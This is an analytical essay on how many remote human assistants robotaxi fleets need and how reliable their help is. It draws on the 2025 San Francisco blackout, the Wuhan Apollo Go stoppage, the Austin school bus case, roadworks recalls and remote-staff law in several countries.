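Loads of 10, 100 and 1,000 then need about 16, 120 and 1,063 people, so the spare staff fall from 63% of the load to 20% and then 6%. With these staff numbers, the Erlang C formula, a more exact calculation that call centres use, gives a roughly 3% to 6% chance that a caller has to wait.

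Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applied the formula to a future in which all American cars drive themselves. He assumed that each car would need help once every 397 hours, as often as Waymo's test cars disengaged in 2018, and that each request would take five minutes. About 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could then serve the whole country. But about 147,000 cars are on the road in Boston alone at a typical moment. If an emergency left all of them needing a remote driver, about seven out of eight would have to wait, even with every operator in the country on duty.

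### When the requests have a common cause

The square-root rule assumes that requests are independent, which they aren't when a power cut or a flood affects many cars at once. Suppose that 1,000 cars normally send one request an hour each, and that each answer takes one minute. The load is about 17 and the rule calls for 25 assistants, so a company with 70 on duty appears to have plenty. Then the traffic lights fail, and all 1,000 cars ask for help within ten minutes. The assistants can answer 700 requests in that time, and they need over four more minutes to answer the other 300.

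The backlog lasts much longer than four minutes if answers take more time or cars need help again. If each answer takes three minutes, 767 cars are still waiting after the first ten minutes, and the last of them gets its answer 33 minutes later. Cars that cross one dark junction also soon reach another. If each car drives for ten minutes between requests, the queue never clears while the power is off. About 300 cars are stopped at any moment if answers take one minute, and about 770 if they take three.

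In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied a related problem in which one car's request creates a batch of tasks. Software simulates several ways the scene could develop and sends each to a different person. In their model, random swings in workload don't average out as batches get bigger, so the number of staff has to grow in proportion to batch size.

The same reasoning applies when a batch comes from many cars at dark junctions. If requests keep 100 people busy on average but arrive in batches of 100, and all the answers take equally long, the company needs about 200 spare people, compared with 20 if the requests were independent. Daw and his colleagues still concluded that remote help takes far fewer people than a safety driver in every car, but they based that on 2018 failure rates and on batches much smaller than a whole city's fleet.

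### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. PG&E, the electricity company, said the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later with about 130,000 customers affected, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across the area, but for the first few hours Waymo's cars had little trouble treating them as four-way stops. Three days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

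At about 5 p.m., however, the cars began sending many more requests for confirmation than usual, and replies slowed. Some cars waited for replies at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

Waymo later told the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic jams caused by the blackout, not to dark signals.

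Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulator's conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. The company released the number three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, it still declined to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority.

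*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to the burning substation had to move another. Seven reports involved blocked buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency thinks its count is far too low because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports.

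Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls totaled two and a half hours, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that a passenger in a motionless car gave up on customer support after about three minutes and got out. The surge had therefore overwhelmed the phone lines meant to connect people with somebody responsible for the car. Mayor Daniel Lurie got through only by contacting Waymo's executives himself.

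Most reports of trouble came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspension stops new rides but leaves hundreds of cars on the street. They must find somewhere to park or drive home, probably through more dark junctions. Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having problems, and called it an "operational management failure". Waymo's incident manager, Sam Cooper, told the March hearing that the company had wanted riders to reach their destinations first.

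### Was it simply a shortage of people?

Waymo's explanation is that too many requests arrived at once, but this is surprisingly hard to reproduce from the public numbers. If all 7,000 crossings had happened between 5 and 7 p.m. and each had needed a one-minute answer, the requests would have kept 58 people busy. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, which matches the number on duty in February. Those assistants also serve other cities, but the assumptions overstate the demand, since the crossings were spread over the day and many cars didn't ask for help.

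So something else probably made the queue longer. Answers may have taken several minutes because the junctions were crowded, or few of the assistants on duty may have been certified for this type of question. Cars may also have sent repeat requests after getting an answer they couldn't use.

Within days of the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who complained about cities subsidising robotaxis, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that Waymo lacked a good system for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when they exceed its capacity. He has noticed this weakness across the industry, and thinks it can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of people would cause.

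Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A system that treats each car as independent may first answer a request from a car at the back of a line, which then has permission to go but no room to move. Assistants need to free certain cars before others, which they can't do if each sees only one car's request. One San Francisco resident counted five Waymos crowding the junction outside his flat. Five assistants working separately might have sent two of them into the same gap, while one assistant who saw the whole junction could have worked out an order for all five.

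Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. That supports Smith's suspicion, though it doesn't prove that bad queuing caused the delays in December.

### Wuhan and the lost connection

Another mass stoppage followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that calls to the police began at 8:57 p.m. A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city.

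Nobody was injured, but 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours. It says the cars stopped where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's computers. In Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was the most likely cause. Baidu had still not published a cause in September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the cars had returned to a few suburban districts after a four-month shutdown.

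If the communication account is right, more assistants would have made no difference in Wuhan, because the cars couldn't use their help. In San Francisco, the cars could request help, but people were too slow to respond. An earthquake might cause both problems at once by damaging the phone network, the roads and perhaps the call centre. Even in December, the power failed at some of Waymo's own facilities, so the company began returning cars to the depot at about 3 p.m.

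### Reserves, recalls and orders to the whole fleet

Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to draw on a much larger workforce in an emergency. Keeping one assistant on duty day and night for each of the 829 cars would cost about $218 million a year at $30 an hour. No company would pay that much to prepare for a few evenings when many cars need help at once.

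People on call are cheaper, but they have to start work quickly. In San Francisco, only 55 minutes passed between the rise in requests and the suspension, so a reserve that needed an hour to log in would have started after the suspension. Waymo could instead train office staff to answer one simple type of question, such as whether a junction is clear. Sharing a pool of staff between cities also helps when only one city needs extra help, as in December.

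Taking cars off the road works faster than adding people. In the example with 1,000 cars, removing 300 before the lights fail would eliminate the queue, because 70 assistants can answer 700 one-minute requests in ten minutes. Jeffrey Tumlin, who used to run San Francisco's transport agency, asked in Futurism how many driverless cars a city should reasonably have on its streets for a given hour, place and weather. A company could partly answer that by using its staffing figures to send out no more cars than it could help in a bad hour.

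Recalling cars is hard because somebody has to decide early, while most of them are still working and earning money. Waymo now has automatic alerts that go off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. It has also become more willing to suspend service, and in May 2026 it did so in five cities because of flooded roads, after one of its empty cars got stuck in Atlanta. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reported that a software fix less than two weeks earlier had failed to prevent this. Passengers lost their rides, but a pause protects people even before engineers find a fix that works.

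Avoiding the need for cars to ask for help is better still. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was small, and admitted after the blackout that they no longer suited its size. It has since added a blackout marker. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, telling the hearing that with the marker, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The change only addresses blackouts, but it could prevent most of the surge they cause, at almost no cost per car.

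The change also removes a check. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may ignore the officer. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because of trouble at junctions where people direct the traffic. Engineers can prepare this kind of fix only for a cause they have thought of. Power cuts were easy to foresee, yet Waymo made the change only after one had blocked the city.

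Marking a blackout on the map is an order to the whole fleet, so one decision replaces hundreds of separate answers. Other orders could close a district, send every car to the kerb or make all of them avoid a bridge. The number of people needed then hardly depends on the number of cars. But wrongly marking a district as blacked out changes how every car there behaves, whereas an assistant who misjudges one junction endangers one car and the people around it. Orders also need a working connection, which Wuhan's cars apparently lost.

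Another remedy is to change what a car does while it waits for help or when nobody can reach it. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a safe stop needs a minimum standard, which would rule out pausing in a busy lane where a human driver wouldn't. If the cars in San Francisco had waited at the kerb, the same queue for help would have annoyed their passengers without holding up an ambulance. A draft Chinese standard, finished in June 2026, similarly requires a car to cope using its onboard system when remote help fails. Making cars wait safely is probably the most valuable of the remedies, because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause in advance. It is also the hardest, since a car surrounded by stationary traffic may have no way to reach the kerb.

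### Permits that depend on the size of the fleet

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor who has advised the federal road safety regulator, want robotaxi companies to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The companies would have to show they could deal with a large-scale failure, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman argues that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. Cummings wants the federal government to make sure there are backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

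Their case is good because the harm can grow faster than the fleet. A crew can clear two stuck cars in an hour, but a thousand stuck cars may block ambulances and the crews coming to move the cars. Crash rates don't measure this danger, and neither do the 50,000 miles of testing that California requires at each stage before a company may offer rides in ordinary cars.

Total fleet size is a crude measure, though. Three thousand cars spread over a dozen cities are less of a risk to any one city than 1,000 cars in a single city centre. If a power cut stopped every car, two companies with 500 cars each could cause the same jam as one company with 1,000, yet both might fall below the threshold. A small company with 50 cars and two remote assistants may also have worse cover than Waymo.

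Regulators could instead limit how many cars a company may run in one area, based on how fast it can clear them. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, and a co-author have proposed requiring companies to take part in emergency simulations. A company could run part of such a test cheaply, without putting any cars on the street, by sending its call centre 1,000 recorded requests in ten minutes. San Francisco's transport authority had drafted a similar scheme two months before the blackout. SFCTA (2025) set out permits in stages, with measures that include unplanned stops longer than 2 minutes and longer than 15 minutes, and the number of vehicles that crews had to retrieve.

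The city can't impose such a system, because the state issues the permits. In February 2026 the city asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to make companies test them with local agencies. The rules California adopted in April partly address this request. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the department may now restrict the size of a company's fleet when public safety requires it. It also says local officials can order all driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and the company has two minutes to pass on the order. The power to restrict a fleet is useful after something has gone wrong, but it isn't the automatic threshold that Koopman and Cummings asked for.

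China reacted more bluntly, suspending new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan stoppage and telling cities to review their safety monitoring, as The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported. Licensing began to resume in some cities in July, after an industry-wide review. The freeze stopped careful companies, as well as Baidu, from expanding.

### Which need sets the minimum

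Better software reduces the everyday load and the number of staff needed to handle it. If the load drops from 25 to 2.5, the staff needed under the square-root rule falls from 35 people to 6. Surges don't shrink in the same way, because their size depends on how many cars the common cause affects. Cars that each ask for help only once a year could still send 1,000 requests in ten minutes if the same unfamiliar problem stopped them all. If people had to answer every request promptly, surges would determine the minimum number of staff, and that number would rise with the size of the fleet, however rare surprises became.

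Companies will almost certainly avoid paying for enough staff on every shift to handle a surge. They can call cars back, send orders to the fleet and improve the way cars stop, all of which take few people. Surges are therefore more likely to limit how many cars a company can run in one place, and to increase how many people it keeps on call, than to increase how many work on an ordinary night.

The hotline for emergency crews is an exception. San Francisco's 31 calls came over about five hours. If each had taken five minutes, they would have kept one person busy about half the time, and by the square-root rule two people would have been enough. Five people could have handled calls arriving in bunches and would still have been a small addition to Waymo's staff. The hotline staff couldn't have moved the cars, but they could have put the one blocking the ambulance at the front of the queue.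 A disaster affecting several cities would require more hotline staff, and they would have to be on duty before it began, because an ambulance crew can't wait for a reserve to log in.

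## Whether remote assistants get rare situations right

A remote assistant who answers within seconds is useful only if the answer is right. People who think robots will always need human help tend to take this for granted, and so do people who think the help will become very cheap. Koopman describes today's robotaxi as a hybrid driver, part computer and part human, and argues that its safety depends on four conditions:

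1. The car must know when to ask. This is hard because machine learning tends to be overconfident in the very situations its training did not cover.
2. The assistant must understand the scene, including what led up to it. A person on the ground may have tripped, or the car may have hit them. There may have been a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant must have enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem.
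4. The answer must be right, because the car often has no means of correcting a wrong one.

Koopman goes a little too far in treating every robotaxi incident in the news as a failure of one of these conditions. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child near a school, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant called 911 afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. Strictly speaking, the assistant lacked time, Koopman's third condition, but no improvement in remote assistance would have provided it.

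### A question about a school bus

The Austin school bus case of 12 January 2026 is a much better test, because the car did request remote help. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's preliminary account. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

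The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo and then the vehicle behind it drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, without a crash.

The car had met Koopman's first condition, and because it was stopped, the assistant had time to look properly. The mistake was therefore human, though investigators have not yet determined its cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

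The assistant may have seen other drivers pass the bus and assumed that its signals were off. Flashing lights can look dark in a single frame of video, although the stop arms should have removed any doubt. The question was also badly worded because it asked two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car had no way to distinguish the two.

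The car might not have waited even if nobody had replied. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described an earlier problem in which its cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again too soon. Waymo had updated the software by 12 January, so the car should have waited, but later violations leave some doubt. If the update worked in this case, the car would have been safer without help.

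### Why the car believed the answer

All seven companies that replied to Senator Edward J. Markey said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt them. Their promises also differed in strength. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", while Waymo wrote only that its system can reject suggestions. The Austin car was able to reject bad advice but followed it anyway.

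A car can check some kinds of advice better than others. It can check a proposed path against its sensors, as the car in Waymo's video did when it waited for the cyclist. When an assistant answers a question about a fact, the car was already unsure, so it has much less to check the answer against. Koopman points out that a car that could reliably recognise a wrong answer about a traffic light would not have needed to ask.

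Some simple probability shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the car thinks there is a 60% chance that the bus's signals are on, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. The rule for updating a belief, known as Bayes' rule, is:

$$\text{odds after "No"} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of "No" if the signals are on}}{\text{chance of "No" if the signals are off}}$$

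Before the answer, the odds that the signals are on are 1.5 to 1. A "No" multiplies those odds by 0.01/0.99, which cuts the chance to about 1.5%. Even if the car had put the chance at 99%, a "No" would have lowered it to 50%. A car that weights its assistants' answers by their record will therefore usually accept the rare wrong ones. Hiring better assistants makes wrong answers rarer, but it also gives the car more reason to accept each one.

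Even when a bus's signals are probably off, the car can wait, because waiting takes a few seconds and passing the bus could kill a child. If Waymo's engineers considered wrongly passing a bus 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are on is below about 0.1%. One assistant's "No" would not make the chance that low. A second assistant's "No" would reduce it to about 0.015% if the two people made mistakes independently, but they might not, since both would be looking at the same video.

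Outsiders know about this mistake partly because the bus had cameras to catch drivers who pass it, and most streets have no such cameras. Waymo's fleet appears to get help at about 20,000 stops a week. If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, assistants would make about 20 mistakes a week at those stops. Nearly all would be harmless, and few people outside the company would hear of them.

### Delay and driving licences

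Markey's office was also worried about how long signals take to travel between cars and assistants, and about who the assistants are. Its report gives these delays for a signal travelling one way:

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, American staff | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 milliseconds | – |
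| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither kind of figure. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. It thinks the range of figures shows that each company is setting its own safety threshold.

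The figures show that overseas staff get a slightly older picture, but not that this leads to worse answers. Waymo's overseas centres add about a fifth of a second to the round trip, and a car at 30 mph travels nine feet in that extra time. The delay would matter if the assistant had to stop a moving car, but it hardly matters when the car is stationary and the assistant needs several seconds to think. In Austin, the office wondered whether the assistant had received outdated information, but the stop arms were out before the question and after the answer, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown the same thing.

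Waiting for a person to become free can cause much longer delays, as it did in the San Francisco power cut. The companies' figures exclude both this wait and the time the person spends thinking. Waymo's remote assistants answer within seconds on average, while Koopman warns that understanding a complex scene may take tens of seconds or longer. Both can be true. If 95 out of 100 requests take three seconds each and the other five take a minute each, the average is under six seconds.

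Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a local driving licence, but not an American one. At the other companies, everyone in this job has an American licence, except a few people at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office calls Waymo's practice an unprecedented risk because the rules of the road vary from country to country.

The concern is reasonable, but the office does not compare mistakes by people with and without American licences. The Austin case does not provide that comparison either. The office asked whether the assistant had an American licence, but the assistant was working in Michigan and presumably had one, as did the five human drivers who passed the bus. Noticing that a stop arm is out takes eyesight and attention. A licence might matter more for questions that depend on the law, such as whether traffic on the far side of a divided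 road must also stop for a school bus (in most states it need not). Waymo could find out by comparing its centres' error rates for each type of question.

### Cars that drove into roadworks

Koopman's first condition failed repeatedly on American freeways in 2026. On 11 and 19 April, a total of six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo imposed another restriction the next day.

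One of the Waymo cars that entered roadworks in May was carrying a couple. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how it sped through the construction zone with police chasing it. According to The Washington Times (2026), a company representative called the car, the couple got out, and Waymo later offered them three free rides.

Waymo's account of the spring incidents doesn't suggest that the cars requested help before entering the roadworks. The company told NHTSA that the cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that doesn't recognise roadworks has no reason to request help with them. A car that detected the cones but was steering away from a higher-priority hazard would have had little time to request help. If an assistant took ten seconds to answer, a car travelling at 65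 mph would cover about 950 feet in that time.

Waymo decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising roadworks and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in them. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had already entered a construction zone. Slowing the car may help the assistants as much as this added ability does, because it gives them time to act. Neither change helps if the car still fails to detect that it might be in roadworks.

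Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and, according to Nusca, gradually restored freeway rides for passengers from late July. By October, the cars were entering closed lanes again. Wilkins reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, the day Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars drove into a closure marked with cones on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The car that tried to get round a police roadblock did so on 10 November.

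A California order that took effect on 11 November barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" there.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. The wording Wilkins quotes again describes cars that failed to recognise and avoid the lanes, so there is no sign that asking for help played a part here either. The other recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car obeyed the officer at first, but then something briefly blocked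 its view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped.

As in the earlier school bus cases, a car stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. A human driver who sees a lorry pass in front of a police officer knows that the officer is still there. A car could ask a person to confirm before it sets off again, as the one in Austin did, but it would have to treat losing sight of the officer as a reason to ask.

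### Leaving the freeway

Before Waymo took its cars off freeways, it had also restricted its service because of flooded roads. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the flooded-road recall, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps while it worked on a permanent fix, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April.

Driverless cars can avoid difficult roads instead of relying on remote help or better software, which weakens the claim that rare situations will always require remote help. California has made access to its freeways depend on what the cars can do. According to Nusca, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Hiring more remote assistants would do little to show this. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can see traffic cones without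 waiting for the car to report them, and can brake.

But a taxi company can't avoid every situation that is difficult for its cars. Keeping them away from school buses would mean suspending service at the start and end of the school day, when many people want a taxi. Police officers may direct traffic at any junction and at any hour. In situations like these, Waymo must either rely on the car's software or ask a person.

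### Why people may get worse at helping

Better software could make remote assistants less able to handle rare situations. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated machinery such as industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator has to step in when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than running the plant on a normal day. But automation has removed the normal work that operators need to learn and keep that skill.

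Besides losing skill, people are slower to recall knowledge they seldom use. An operator who steps in suddenly also needs time to work out what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on operator training.

The argument applies only partly to remote assistance. Assistants' practice depends on how many requests each of them receives, not on how many each car sends. If requests fall to a tenth and the company employs a tenth as many assistants, each stays as busy as before. But each assistant still gets little practice with rare types of request. A type of question that comes up once in a million miles would have reached Waymo's staff about four times a week in February 2026. Since it takes about 300 people to keep 70 on duty, each would have received that type of question about once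 every 75 weeks.

Specialisation would help, because if only ten people handled that type of question, each would get it about every two and a half weeks. But if they worked in shifts, only two or three would be on duty at a time, which would leave little cover if several cars sent the same question at once.

Remote assistants have an advantage over Bainbridge's operators because many of them drive to work, while the operators had no way to practise running a chemical plant outside their jobs. The advantage is smaller for staff in the Philippines, who practise on different roads, and it may fade over time. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. Similarly, a remote assistant hired in 2045 may have little driving experience after a lifetime of riding in robotaxis.

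She also described how poorly people watch for rare events. Waymo's staff partly avoid this problem because they wait for a question instead of watching the road. A similar problem could arise if nearly every question of a certain kind has the same answer, since someone who has just confirmed 200 clear junctions may not look very hard at the next one. Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, when the targets are rare.

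Airports keep screeners alert by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. A robotaxi company could likewise mix old scenes with known answers into the live requests it sends its assistants. This would keep them alert, give them practice at rare questions, and show the company how often they were wrong. It would work less well for new situations, because the company would have no old scenes of them to send.

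No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often trained remote assistants misread the scenes that robotaxis send them. *Don't blame me*, the experiment with the simulated drone, examined how responsible people felt, not how often they misread scenes. The companies do not appear to have published error rates either. Waymo could calculate an error rate from its records, at least for questions whose answers became clear later.

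### What the crash record combines

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, according to company figures that Nusca reports. This is good evidence that the cars and their assistants together drive more safely than people do. The figures cover the spring freeway incidents but not the autumn ones.

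The record can't show how much of this safety comes from the assistants, because the cars could request help throughout. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had five. Waymo would report 95% fewer crashes, however many the assistants had prevented or caused. If the assistants had prevented another ten, the software alone would have had 15, or 85% fewer than the human drivers. If they had prevented none and caused two of the five, the software alone would have had three, or 97% fewer.

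The software is probably the main direct reason the cars are safe, since serious crashes usually develop faster than a remote assistant can respond. But the assistants may also have made the cars safer without directly preventing any crashes. Because an assistant can soon get a stopped car moving again, engineers can program cars to stop whenever the software's confidence is low. Without that help, they would have to let cars block the road more often or keep driving with less certainty.

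Very rare mistakes might not show up in the record. If wrong advice killed someone once in a billion miles on average, there would be about a 24% chance of at least one such death in 270 million miles. Illegal manoeuvres that hurt nobody, like the one in Austin, don't count as crashes, however dangerous they were.

Waymo could separate the two contributions better than anyone outside the company. Its engineers could replay a large sample of recorded requests in simulation without the answers, and count how many crashes the answers had prevented and how many they had caused. The engineers would have to guess how other drivers would have reacted, which makes the results less certain in heavy traffic. For the car on East Oltorf Street, they would only need to see whether the simulated car waited for the bus.

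## What the law requires of remote staff

A robotaxi could not legally drive in California with nobody on call, even if it judged every school bus correctly. Since 1 July 2026, state law has required makers of driverless vehicles to keep a telephone line for the emergency services. Someone must answer it within 30 seconds whenever one of their vehicles is on a public road.

Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency worker move it, or make it move as the worker directs. Each car also needs a voice device so that a firefighter standing beside it can reach such a person, again within 30 seconds. Driverless lorries of 10,001 pounds or more do not need the voice device, but their makers must still have the phone line.

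California's statute calls for a "remote human operator", so an AI agent would not meet the requirement even if it answered immediately and could move the car as a firefighter directed. The state will require this one kind of remote human help until its legislature changes the law, however good the cars or the AI agents become.

The 30-second limit applies only to calls from emergency officials. The California DMV's deployment rules also require a way for passengers to talk to remote staff if the car fails, but they set no time limit for an answer. Under these rules, Emily, the driver stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light, would still have had nobody to call but 911.

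The same rules don't seem to require a company to give its cars driving advice. They require a link through which a car can seek help "as applicable", and their standards for remote staff apply to a manufacturer "that provides" such support. A company whose cars never requested help could presumably close that part of its call centre and keep only the hotline. Five people on duty could have handled the hotline calls during San Francisco's blackout, so the legal minimum is far smaller than Waymo's current staff.

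### Rules for those who advise and those who drive

The California DMV requires companies that use remote assistants to train and certify them for each type of request they answer. The assistants need a driving licence and must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop. Each company also has to describe how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time, but the rules set no ratio of staff to cars.

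Remote drivers face stricter rules than remote assistants. Each driver needs a state permit, three years with a valid licence and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. The California DMV had planned to require permits for assistants too. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped the idea because assistants do not drive, and because they change jobs so often that individual permits would burden the industry.

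The requirements therefore depend heavily on the distinction between advising and driving, which Koopman doubts can be maintained. Under California's rules, someone who remotely drives a car out of a lane at 2 mph needs a permit and a clean record. An assistant who tells a car that a school bus has its signals off needs only training and a licence, although a wrong answer could do much more harm.

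The licence can come from another country, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines can continue their work. The department confirmed this to legislators, according to Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The committee also found that remote drivers of robotaxis have no limit on their working hours, whereas remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, and ordinary taxi drivers may not drive for more than 12 hours a day without a six-hour break.

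California requires the manufacturer to prove, with insurance, a bond or its own funds, that it could pay court judgments for deaths, injuries and damage. These rules do not make a remote assistant personally liable, though ordinary injury law still applies. Police can give the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic rule, but the notice carries no set fine.

### Germany, Britain, Japan and the European Union

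German law gives remote staff a larger part in the car's decisions. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated system and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor may look after several vehicles and need not watch them all the time.

If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and a car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop, propose a way round and wait for the supervisor's approval. Better software would not remove the need for that approval, because the Act requires a person to decide whether to break a traffic rule. The car must never carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, even if the supervisor orders it. Seven American companies voluntarily gave Senator Markey much the same promise.

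A German driverless car must also stop in the safest place it can find if it loses its radio connection to the supervisor. This is sensible for a car that depends on help, but if the mobile network failed across a city, every driverless car there would have to stop, including those that could have driven home without help. The legal duty to keep a person within reach could then cause a stoppage similar to the one in Wuhan.

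Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed organisations, called operators, to take general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys when nobody on board is responsible for the driving. The company that obtains authorisation for the vehicle is responsible for how it drives, and may also be the operator. The Act leaves most details, including staffing, to later regulations, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

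Japan's rules, in force since April 2023, come closest to requiring continuous supervision. A company that runs driverless vehicles must appoint a supervisor, who may sit in the vehicle or at a remote screen. A remote supervisor must keep checking that the monitoring equipment works and end the trip if it fails. After a crash, the supervisor calls the emergency services and sends someone to the scene.

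The European Union's 2022 type-approval regulation covers vehicle design and leaves daily operation to national law. It mentions a remote operator only where the manufacturer's safety plan includes one, and does not allow that person to drive. In principle, a manufacturer could get approval for a car with no remote operator, but the car could drive itself in Germany only with a technical supervisor.

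| Place | Who must be reachable | What they must be able to do | Fixed ratio | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A remote human operator, for emergency officials, within 30 seconds | Immobilise the car, release it or have it moved | No | Whoever is liable under injury law; the maker must prove it can pay |
| Germany | A technical supervisor | Switch off the system, approve manoeuvres, contact passengers | No | The vehicle's keeper, through compulsory insurance |
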